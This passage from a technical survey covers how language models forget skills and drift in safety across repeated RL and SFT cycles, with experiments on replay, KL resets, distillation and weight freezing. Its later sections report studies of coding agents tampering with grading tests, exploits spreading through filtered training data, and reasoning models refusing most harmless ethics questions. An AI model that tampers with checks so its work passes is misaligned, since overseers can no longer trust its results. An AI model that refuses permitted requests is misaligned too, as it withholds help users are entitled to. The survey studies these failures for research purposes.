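An objective that has stopped improving and hardly fluctuates has a score $s_k$ of about 1. The format reward reached this point within about 50 steps, so its weight fell and training shifted toward the correct-reasoning objective, which kept fluctuating.

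The formula gives the least weight to the skill that is getting worse, which is odd for a method meant to counter forgetting. For example, if one loss falls from 0.6 to 0.4 between the two windows, a second stays level, and a third rises from 0.4 to 0.6, their weights are about 1.10, 0.97 and 0.93. The differences are small because a temperature of 5 flattens them.

Even so, RECAP did better than mixtures with fixed weights:

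| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LISA (locating objects) | OCRBench v2 (text in images) | MMMU-Pro (academic questions) | MathVerse (maths with diagrams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Equal mixture, fixed weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Replay with fixed weights restored object location but lost almost a third of the gain on MathVerse, while RECAP kept the whole gain. Such mild reweighting made a surprisingly large difference, and repeated runs would show how much of it is noise. The LISA result also overstates general retention, because the replay data trained nearly the same skill. A better test would measure perception skills that neither the reasoning problems nor the replay data cover.

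### What mixing costs

General data take up part of every batch, so a run with a replay share of $p$ needs $1/(1-p)$ times as many steps to cover the same amount of new data. That is 1.25 times as many for a 20% share and twice as many for 50%. Too much weight on old data also holds back the new skill. When Shi and colleagues raised the weight of the general loss from 0.25 to 4, Qwen3-4B forgot slightly less but lost a quarter of its gain on new facts. Replay can add more compute in an RL phase, since each extra prompt needs several sampled responses.

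Mixtures can also combine conflicting response styles. If general answers are short and direct while RL trajectories reason at length, the model has to learn from the prompt which style to use, and it may choose wrongly when a prompt resembles both kinds of data. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, RECAP cut the average length of reasoning on the reasoning task from 67 words to 27. This saved computation without lowering accuracy on that task, but the same change could hurt performance on problems that need long reasoning. Drayson's mixture contained examples with and without reasoning so that Nemotron would still be able to switch between the two.

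Stored answers become a problem as the model improves. If an old dataset answers 70% of its prompts correctly and the current model would answer 85% correctly, fitting the dataset exactly makes the model worse. On-policy replay, in which the current model answers the old prompts again, avoids this. But if the preceding RL phase has made the model's essays worse, replaying its new essays will train the next model to write that way. For essay prompts, answers from the checkpoint before RL may then be a better target, even though they are off-policy.

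## Keeping the model close to earlier checkpoints

Besides using an earlier checkpoint to answer old prompts, engineers can penalise the new model for moving away from it, average the two models' weights, or use the checkpoint as a teacher that scores the new model's responses token by token. Limiting drift restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones, so it protects old skills partly by slowing new learning. Engineers can use a teacher more selectively, because they can restrict it to prompts that the older checkpoint handled better.

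### How small steps add up

RL usually keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model with the penalty $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference. Over several cycles, engineers can keep the same reference or reset it to the latest checkpoint. A reset happens by default if each RL phase uses the newly fine-tuned model as its reference.

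A limit measured from the latest checkpoint is weaker than it looks. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, such as answering a prompt correctly. Pinsker's inequality links it to KL:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

If every cycle ends within 0.02 nats of the last one, total variation grows by at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$ per cycle. These distances can add up, so after five cycles

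$$\text{TV}(\pi_0, \pi_5) \le 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

A model can come close to this worst case. Its success rate on a prompt could fall from 73% to 64%, 55%, 45%, 36% and finally 27%, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats or less at each step. The KL divergence between the last model and the first would be 0.46 nats, 23 times the limit for one cycle.

The bound applies to whole responses, but training software often reports KL per token. A KL of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 5,000-token response, which makes the bound useless. The bound also covers only the prompts on which engineers measure the divergence.

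Measuring from a fixed reference stops the drift from adding up, but a limit of 0.02 nats would leave little room to learn. If the model answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, that limit would let the rate rise only to about 16%, while keeping only the correct responses would require a divergence of 2.3 nats. A strict limit therefore makes sense on general prompts, where engineers want nothing to change. The ordinary penalty instead applies to the prompts that RL is supposed to improve.

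### Resetting the reference

Suppose each RL phase reaches its optimum exactly, with the same reward and the same $\beta$, and the reference moves to the latest policy every time. After $k$ phases the policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single phase with a penalty of $\beta/k$ has the same optimum as $k$ phases with resets and a penalty of $\beta$. In the earlier example of two equally likely methods, with a reward for algebra only and $\beta = 0.5$, the first phase raises the probability of algebra to 88%. Five phases with resets raise it above 99.99%, as would one phase with $\beta = 0.1$.

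Lowering $\beta$ may not be enough, because training can stall before it reaches the optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model finds the best response at least once in six attempts. With a fixed reference or no penalty, a basic policy-gradient method first makes that response exponentially rare, even though the average reward keeps rising. This can happen because other good responses start out more common and gain probability faster. Once the best response has almost disappeared, the gradient that would bring it back is tiny, and training stalls.

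A fixed penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to its starting checkpoint would also keep it from getting near the maximum reward. If the penalty's reference model is reset to the latest checkpoint after each round, every round can use a strong penalty, and the small improvements add up. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts the model will still produce the best responses at least half as often as the base model did. Their full guarantees for algorithms similar to PPO and GRPO assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of frozen features. The guarantees also cover only the trained task, so a model could satisfy them and still lose other abilities, such as translation.

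The best-known practical use is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it addresses a stall after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL from a fixed reference outweighs the reward. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe using it at NVIDIA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, which took about 16,000 GPU hours. Whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages.

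When the first stage of training continued without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, scores began to improve again. Over the whole run, average scores rose by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in code and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain in puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

It is hard to say how much the resets contributed. Each one changed both the reference and the optimizer, and later stages also added data, penalised unfinished responses and increased the number of samples. The penalty was small too, with $\beta = 0.0001$. It adds

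$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

to the coefficient of each sampled token, so it matches an advantage of 1 only when the reference considers the token about 10,000 times as likely as the current model does. That might happen during the sudden KL spikes the researchers observed, but a few such tokens would then account for most of the effect. All the benchmarks also belonged to the trained domains, so the run provides no evidence about other skills.

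Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a tuned fixed penalty more directly. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often a separate reward model preferred the result to a reference summary:

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

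Although lowering $\beta$ and using resets have the same optimum, lowering $\beta$ did not match the results of the resets when training Pythia 1B. On general requests, resets had no consistent advantage over a fixed penalty. With Qwen models of three sizes, resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, while the fixed penalty scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Neither experiment measured forgetting.

If an RL phase has made the model's explanations worse, resetting the reference also makes the old ones harder to restore, because the penalty then keeps the model close to the worse version. Engineers should therefore test old skills before each reset and keep the previous reference in case they need it.

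### Smaller steps and low-rank adapters

SFT usually has no KL penalty, so engineers limit drift by changing the weights less. The simplest way is to lower the learning rate. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues described earlier, this reduced forgetting, but the models never learned the new task as well as they did at a higher rate.

Low-rank adapters instead limit the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix can change, which is set by the adapter's rank. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers, 1.6% of the matrix's 16.8 million. A change in a single direction can still be large, and it can affect any prompt whose internal representation has a component in that direction.

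Results with adapters vary accordingly. They almost eliminated forgetting in Hu and colleagues' RL runs on a robot model. When Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) tested them during SFT on company documents, the model learned fewer of the new facts and still got worse at following instructions. The two studies differ in model, task and training method, but they suggest that an adapter can't make up for off-policy data. Engineers can, however, remove an adapter or scale it down if old skills suffer.

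### Freezing the weights that RL changed

A more targeted limit protects only the weights that the last RL phase changed. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* starts from an experiment in which researchers trained a model with SFT or RL, then reset a random half of its weights to their original values. The RL model's average score fell from 35.5 to 29.9, but the SFT model's only fell from 29.3 to 28.4. If SFT changes many weights unnecessarily, engineers can block some of those changes with little effect on the model's score.

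The resulting method, MIFO, alternates short RL and SFT phases and limits SFT in three ways:

- **Fewer questions.** SFT covers only questions that the model solved at most once in eight attempts during RL. A stronger model supplies the solutions.
- **Fewer tokens.** The loss counts only the 20% of tokens in each solution at which the model's entropy is highest.
- **Fewer weights.** SFT leaves half of the model's parameter groups, such as individual weight matrices, untouched.

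To choose which groups to freeze, MIFO measures how far each group $j$ moved during RL phase $i$ and combines this with the score from earlier phases:

$$\tilde C_i^{\,j} = \alpha\,C_{i-1}^{\,j} + (1-\alpha)\,\big\|\theta_{\text{end},i}^{\,j} - \theta_{\text{start},i}^{\,j}\big\|_2, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The method freezes the half of the groups with the highest scores during SFT and unfreezes them when RL resumes. It sets the other groups' scores to zero, so it soon loses its record of weights that mattered only in an early phase. The formula also tends to give large matrices higher scores, since it adds up changes over all their entries.

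Adding these limits to interleaved training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five maths tests and MMLU-Pro:

| Training | Average score | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved RL and SFT | 34.0 | 4,421 |
| With token selection | 39.2 | 3,246 |
| With freezing | 38.4 | 4,490 |
| With both (MIFO) | 40.0 | 2,518 |

Freezing alone added 4.4 points, but only 0.8 when added to token selection, so the two methods probably prevent much of the same damage. The researchers inferred reduced forgetting from better scores and smaller updates, but didn't check which problems the model had solved earlier and later failed. They also didn't try freezing a random half of the groups in the interleaved runs, which would show whether it matters which weights are frozen during SFT or only how many.

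MIFO averaged 54.3 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 50.6 for ReLIFT and 49.3 for SFT followed by RL. These margins should be read with some caution, because SFT alone reached 53.8 on the same tests after Limozin and colleagues fixed the software bugs. MIFO still used only about 1.5% as much SFT data as SRFT. However, the solutions it used for SFT came from a stronger model, so it is unclear how much freezing would help when SFT uses the RL model's own trajectories.

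### Averaging weights

Engineers can also partly undo a phase after it ends by taking a weighted average of the new weights and those of an earlier checkpoint, where a coefficient $\alpha$ sets the share of the new weights. Liu and colleagues used this method to repair an overtrained model.

Averaging works best when training has gone further than it needed to. Suppose the log-odds of success change in proportion to the weights. Training raises success on a new task from 12% to 99.97%, but lowers it on an old task from 95% to 27%. Averaging the two models equally gives 95% on the new task and 73% on the old one. The new skill loses little because its log-odds were far higher than necessary. If training had stopped at 88% on the new task, the average would have scored only 50% on it. Real networks don't behave this neatly, so engineers have to test several values of $\alpha$.

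The experiment behind MIFO roughly indicates how much improvement averaging might lose. Resetting a random half of the weights to their old values produces, on average, the same weights as setting $\alpha = 0.5$. After this reset, the RL model lost more than a quarter of its improvement over the base model, while the SFT model lost only about 6%. Random resetting also adds noise that averaging would not, so both figures may be too high. Still, they suggest averaging the models from before and after an SFT phase, so that both contain the RL gains.

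### On-policy distillation in place of SFT

All these limits act on an SFT phase that still learns from stored responses. On-policy distillation, the method behind the smaller Qwen3 models, replaces them with the student's own. Its loss is the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, which for the token at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

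Thinking Machines Lab implemented it with ordinary RL software in four steps:

1. The student writes a few responses to each prompt.
2. The teacher reads them and computes the probability it would have given to each token. This needs no generation, only one pass through the network.
3. The training program gives each token an advantage of $\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_\theta$.
4. A policy-gradient step raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. The student then writes new responses.

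If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6, the token's advantage is +0.41 when the teacher gives it 0.9 and −1.79 when the teacher gives it 0.1. GRPO instead normally applies one advantage to the whole response, so a correct step in a failed solution gets the same penalty as the mistake.

The difference from SFT is clearest when student and teacher are the same model. Every advantage is then exactly zero, so the weights don't change. SFT gives every token a coefficient of 1, so its updates cancel only on average, and each finite batch moves the weights a little. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers to chat prompts, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. This is a cleaner test than the Self-SFT runs described earlier, because no filter had changed the distribution.

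Distillation can also transfer what a model learned through RL. In another experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths by RL, then distilled the result back into the untrained base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and the lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation. This resembles a cycle that restarts from the base model, with distillation in place of SFT on filtered trajectories. The lab reported only maths scores and KL for this run, so the results don't show whether the student also avoided RL's side effects.

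The teacher can reward a method only if the student sometimes produces it. The lab therefore ran SFT first when the student lacked the relevant knowledge.

Distillation may help most with long responses, because small errors have more chances to ruin the rest of the response. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a fatal error, 84% of 1,700-token responses will avoid one, but only 20% of 16,000-token responses will. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026), a study of compressing Qwen3-8B, shows a similar pattern. After compression and supervised training, the model's score fell from 93.5 to 92.3 on GSM8K, where responses are short, and from 56.1 to 28.8 on GPQA, where they are long. On-policy distillation raised the scores to 95.2 and 51.1. Compression damages a model differently from RL or SFT, but errors can build up in the same way over the long trajectories in a cycle.

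### Restoring instruction following after new facts

An old checkpoint can serve as a teacher even if the model has since learned things that the checkpoint doesn't know. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by teaching Qwen3-8B the contents of internal company documents. To limit forgetting, it mixed in chat prompts answered by the original Qwen3-8B. It then distilled from the original model on chat prompts alone. The scores are percentages:

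| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions (IF-eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distillation from the original | 41 | 83 |

No mixture of documents and chat data kept instruction following at its original level, but distillation recovered four of the six lost points. Measured knowledge of the documents also rose by five points, although the teacher had never seen them. The student probably already had the facts and became better at answering questions, which fits the earlier evidence that seemingly forgotten knowledge can be suppressed rather than lost.

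The lab proposes alternating between learning new material and distilling from an earlier version of the model to recover old behaviour, but it ran only one round. The distillation prompts also resembled the test of instruction following, and the lab didn't try to repair the model that had fallen to 45%. A cycle of RL and SFT could also distil from an earlier version, using general prompts, after each RL phase, but the result doesn't show how well a skill would survive without prompts for it.

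Self-distillation doesn't need an old checkpoint, because the teacher is a copy of the current model with extra context. *ACLArena* found a sharp drop in instruction following with one such method, which is a reason for caution. This copy may have forgotten the same things as the student, and sampling from the student isn't enough to protect an old skill if the teacher has lost it too.

### Distillation between RL stages

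Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, use several earlier checkpoints in one pipeline. Their NVIDIA model has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. After one large SFT phase, it went through these stages:

1. RL on following instructions, for about 180 steps.
2. RL on science questions, tool use and structured output, for about 70 steps.
3. On-policy distillation from three teachers, for 40 to 50 steps.
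4. RL on human preferences, for about 30 steps.
5. RL on long documents, then on competitive programming, then on software engineering.

The distillation stage sits in the middle because the first two stages had side effects. RL on tasks with checkable answers often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt maths, and training on strict instructions could make its answers less appealing to people. Each prompt had a teacher suited to its domain:

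| Domain | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Maths | The checkpoint after SFT, before any RL |
| Human preferences | A separate copy of that checkpoint, trained by RL on preferences |
| Instructions, science and tools | A checkpoint from the first two RL stages |

The maths teacher was the model from before RL, which SFT had already made very good at maths. All three teachers came from the same SFT model, so they shared a vocabulary with the student and behaved similarly.

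The clearest recovery was in maths. In a comparison using only maths prompts, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher's score, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the recovery amounts to about two thirds of a problem, averaged over repeated attempts. The released model scored 92.4, so the later RL stages don't seem to have reversed the recovery.

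Distillation also raised the score on difficult prompts in ArenaHard v2, a test of open-ended requests, from 71.5 to 85.5, and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. This took 52 steps, while RL on preferences reached 80.7 and 71.2 after 160 steps. These gains are better described as transfer than as recovery, because a separately trained teacher supplied the skill. The step counts also exclude the teacher's training. Yang and colleagues say that distillation recovers other losses too, but they give no scores for instruction following or tool use before and after this stage.

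They put few limits on drift in most RL stages and used distillation to recover lost performance afterward. They set the KL penalty to zero in the RL stages on instructions, tools and long documents. They added a penalty of 0.03 only in the stage on human preferences, to protect other skills.

*GLM-5* reports that optimising for one objective after another could gradually erode earlier abilities. To recover them, the last training stage used the final checkpoints from earlier SFT and RL stages as teachers, with prompts drawn from the teachers' RL training sets. Each advantage comes from comparing the teacher with the student, so one response per prompt is enough, instead of the group that GRPO needs. Because this stage comes last, no later training can undo what it restores, but skills missing from those training sets get no direct protection. The paper's description of this stage does not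 isolate its effect on scores.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as a memory of an earlier training stage. It also reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced a mixed RL stage with distillation from several teachers to merge specialists. Other developers still use RL after merging. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) trained specialists with RL, merged them through SFT on their trajectories, and finished with another RL phase. Another recent system was trained with two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers, which were updated for the second round.

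### Costs, and when an old checkpoint holds the model back

Storing checkpoints is cheap compared with training, but running them takes memory and time. At two bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter teacher occupies 60 gigabytes, and three occupy 180 if engineers keep them all loaded. The requirements of each method differ:

| Method | Earlier weights needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
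| KL penalty | One reference model | The reference scores every sampled response |
| Low learning rate | None | More steps to learn the same amount |
| Low-rank adapter | The frozen weights it modifies | None; usually saves memory |
| Freezing what RL changed | The model at the start of the RL phase | Very little |
| Weight averaging | One checkpoint | Tests of several averages |
| On-policy distillation | One or more teachers | New responses from the student, scored by a teacher |

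In Thinking Machines Lab's main maths experiment, a teacher with four times as many parameters as the student would account for about half the computation. An earlier checkpoint of the same model is no larger than the student, so it would account for a smaller share.

Every method that uses an old checkpoint depends on that checkpoint's behaviour being worth keeping. Distilling from an old teacher, like training on stored answers, makes the student worse at anything it has since learned to do better. Distillation can also bring back old faults, such as a habit of padding answers. A KL penalty towards the old checkpoint, or averaging with it, has the same effect less visibly, pulling the model back towards the old success rate.

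One safeguard is to choose the teacher for each domain separately. Yang and colleagues did this by picking the checkpoint with the best validation score. Engineers can repeat the choice after every cycle and replace a teacher only when a newer checkpoint does better on repeated samples. They can leave out prompts from domains where the current model is already the best.

A checkpoint with a higher average score may still have lost a method that the old one used to solve a few of the problems. Comparing pass@k on the same problems would help reveal this, and engineers could keep the old checkpoint as the teacher for just those prompts. When the two checkpoints produce different essays or advice, there may be no reliable score to decide between them, so someone has to judge which behaviour the next model should keep.

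## Refusals, honesty and reward exploits across cycles

Rewards for correct maths and code don't encourage a model to refuse to help with a crime or to admit when a question has no answer, so a cycle can erode both behaviours while the scores engineers watch go up. Averages can hide the loss. *Retaining by Doing*, for example, averages two safety tests with maths and general knowledge into a single score. A cycle can also reinforce unwanted behaviour, when a model learns during RL to earn reward without doing the task and SFT then turns this into a habit.

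Most of the evidence on both problems comes from a single training phase or from SFT followed by RL. The exception is OpenAI's account of a verbal habit, in which RL outputs entered the SFT data of a later model.

### Refusals after reasoning training

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,418 harmful prompts before and after reasoning training and counted harmful answers with an automatic classifier. In two models trained by SFT on long reasoning, the share of harmful answers rose by 25 percentage points on average. In six models trained by RL on maths or code, it fell by 3 points. The researchers conclude that RL with checkable rewards preserves safety.

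That average is misleading. The whole fall comes from two runs on a maths model that, before RL, gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest dataset. In the other four runs the rate rose, by between 1 and 4 points. The fairest comparison uses the one model that went through both kinds of training:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Harmful answers to 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
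| RL on maths | 15.7% |
| SFT on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| SFT on reasoning (s1.1) | 50.3% |

RL did some damage here, though much less than SFT. It can do far more, as in the earlier GRPO run without prior SFT, where the safety score collapsed.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect little change in safety. RL makes rewarded responses more common, so it affects safety on a given prompt only if those responses are more or less safe than the others. A maths reward doesn't distinguish between responses to a harmful prompt, so the optimal policy would answer that prompt exactly as before. But a network uses the same weights for maths and for refusals, and the theorem doesn't cover how changing those weights to improve maths affects refusals.

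Long reasoning in the training data seems to partly explain why SFT weakens refusals. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares models trained on maths solutions with long reasoning to models trained on matched solutions without it. After training with the reasoning, 67.3% of responses to harmful requests contained a rationale for complying, such as an educational purpose, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before either kind of training. The SFT phase of a cycle often uses long trajectories too, and a filter for correct answers keeps only those that end with an answer.

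Reasoning training can also make a model refuse too much. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The SFT models refused 82.7% of short, harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the original models. On neutral prompts, however, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the originals, 31.4% after RL and 41.9% after SFT. RL increased stereotyped answers the most. A rising refusal rate on its own doesn't mean a model is safer, so engineers need to test harmless prompts alongside harmful ones.

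### What safety data restore and cost

The usual remedy for a loss of safety is another round of SFT on examples of safe behaviour. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training raised a model's harmfulness score from 16.7 to 60.4. Safety SFT then lowered the score but also reduced reasoning accuracy, the "tax" of the title.

Safety training can also make models refuse more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request that the prompt stated directly, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

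The wording of the safety examples affects this trade-off. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites them to be closer to the model's own writing. After training on one rewritten dataset, the model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of test prompts, compared with 17.1% after ordinary SFT. With two other datasets, it kept more of its reasoning accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that a model forgets less when its training data resemble its own output.

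RL is another option. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a model trained by RL for safety scored higher than one trained by SFT in nearly every risk category. SFT's effect on reasoning depended on dataset quality. All of these repairs were made only once, after reasoning training, so they don't show whether the restored refusals would survive another RL phase.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Reasoning training also makes models less likely to admit that they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with missing information and some based on a false premise. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. They did worse even on maths and science, which their training had emphasised.

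The same researchers followed Tülu 3, an openly documented model, through SFT, preference training and RL on checkable tasks. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages, then declined during RL. On questions with missing context, however, it dropped sharply during SFT. The researchers suggest that the SFT data contained few such questions.

Some of this ability probably survives. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, and they abstained more often when a system prompt described when to do so.

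The reward is a simple explanation for why models say "I don't know" less often after RL. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, "I don't know" can never earn more than a guess. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) ran PPO on about 40,000 maths problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before RL and 8% afterwards.

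They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward:

| Test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems: "I don't know" | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions: "I don't know" | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K: correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500: correct | 72% | 72% |
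| AMC 2023: correct | 57% | 50% |

The new reward also explains the drawback. If a model estimates that a problem has probability $u$ of being unanswerable and that it has probability $c$ of answering correctly, abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $c$. On a hard problem with $u = 0.1$ and $c = 0.05$, abstaining earns more, even though the problem is probably solvable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable, so the training data added to this effect.

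The 99% on factual questions doesn't show that the model can tell which ones it should answer, because all the answerable tests were in maths. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The share of unanswerable problems needed in training also varied. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed with 10% and needed 30%.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) measures the trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions in models that answer from retrieved documents. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Before fine-tuning, the model had correctly answered 43.2% of the 395 answerable questions that it later declined.

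In a cycle, filtering could worsen the loss of abstention. A filter that keeps only correct answers discards every "I don't know", so the SFT phase has no examples of abstention. Engineers can avoid this by including unanswerable prompts when they sample trajectories and counting abstention as the correct response to them. None of these studies tested that remedy or tracked abstention through an SFT phase after RL.

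### A flawed trajectory in the training data

The filter can also preserve unwanted behaviour. Suppose a coding agent can't solve a problem, and in one of 16 attempts it tampers with the tests that grade its work. The tests now pass, so GRPO gives this attempt a large positive advantage, and tampering becomes more likely.

When engineers later sample trajectories for SFT, they run the same tests, and the flawed trajectory passes again. No honest attempt at this problem succeeded, so the dataset's only examples of it are exploits. SFT trains the model to imitate them, and the next RL phase starts from a policy that tampers more often.

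OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real loop of this kind, though the habit involved was harmless. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "nerdy" personality on request. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, the reward for this personality was higher for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other outputs for the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

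During RL, the habit also spread to outputs without the personality prompt. OpenAI then found many examples of it in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Without a comparison to a GPT-5.5 trained on filtered data, it is unclear how much SFT added to the effect of RL.

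### Is filtering by outcome enough?

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested how much harm a few exploits can do after passing a filter. They built a number puzzle in which a model could either find a valid formula or tamper with the files that defined and tested the problem. A second check, not used in the reward, recorded whether the formula was valid.

The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200. When the researchers trained eight models by RL alone, only two learned to cheat. They then gave the other models SFT on the filtered solutions before RL. The cheating rate was close to zero at the start of RL, but it eventually reached 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% in two smaller models.

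Removing the cheating solutions before SFT prevented the problem. With the same RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any version. So the filter had failed because it used the same tests that a model could tamper with.

Such a small share can matter because RL takes so many samples. If a model cheats in 1.2% of its attempts, about 18% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one exploit. When a group has no honest successes, the exploits get all the positive reward.

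Cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's apparently successful solutions that relied on an exploit rose from 3% to 38%. These exploits differed from the ones in the puzzle, which suggests that the model had learned a general tendency to cheat as well as a particular trick. A language model judged these cases, and it agreed with human reviewers only to a moderate to substantial degree.

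This experiment ran SFT on another model's solutions and then RL, so it doesn't cover a full cycle. With ordinary random sampling, its final model cheated in 85% of attempts. If the next SFT phase used that model's trajectories that passed the tests, at least 85% of them would be exploits.

### Clean answers with suspicious reasoning

Removing every exploit may not be enough if the reasoning behind the clean answers remains. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment on coding problems that each included one wrong test. A system prompt urged GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests at any cost, and the model wrote code tailored to the wrong test 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and checked them, which left 146 examples.

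They then fine-tuned the same model on these honest answers without the system prompt. The model cheated more than before, although no training example contained an exploit. It cheated nearly as much as a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on exploits alone.

This probably happened because the examples taught a way of thinking. Half of them contained reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32% contained a stated intention to pass them. Training on the examples without the reasoning would test this explanation, but the researchers didn't run that experiment. They also doubt that this mechanism explains why today's leading models exploit rewards.

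The experiment had one SFT phase and no RL. It is relevant to cycles because an RL model may learn to reason about its grader even in trajectories that end honestly. Engineers who change the prompt between sampling and SFT could then train a model to respond to ordinary requests with that reasoning.

### Traits without visible signs

In principle, a trait could also pass through data that never mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examine this effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A system prompt gives a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of wolves, and the teacher generates sequences of random-looking numbers. Researchers remove everything except the numbers, then fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 sequences. The copy sometimes acquires the preference.

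Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the training method and the prompt. In one set of runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before training. This rose to 50.4% after training with a LoRA adapter of rank 32, but only to 10.3% with rank 512. Updating all the weights removed the effect.

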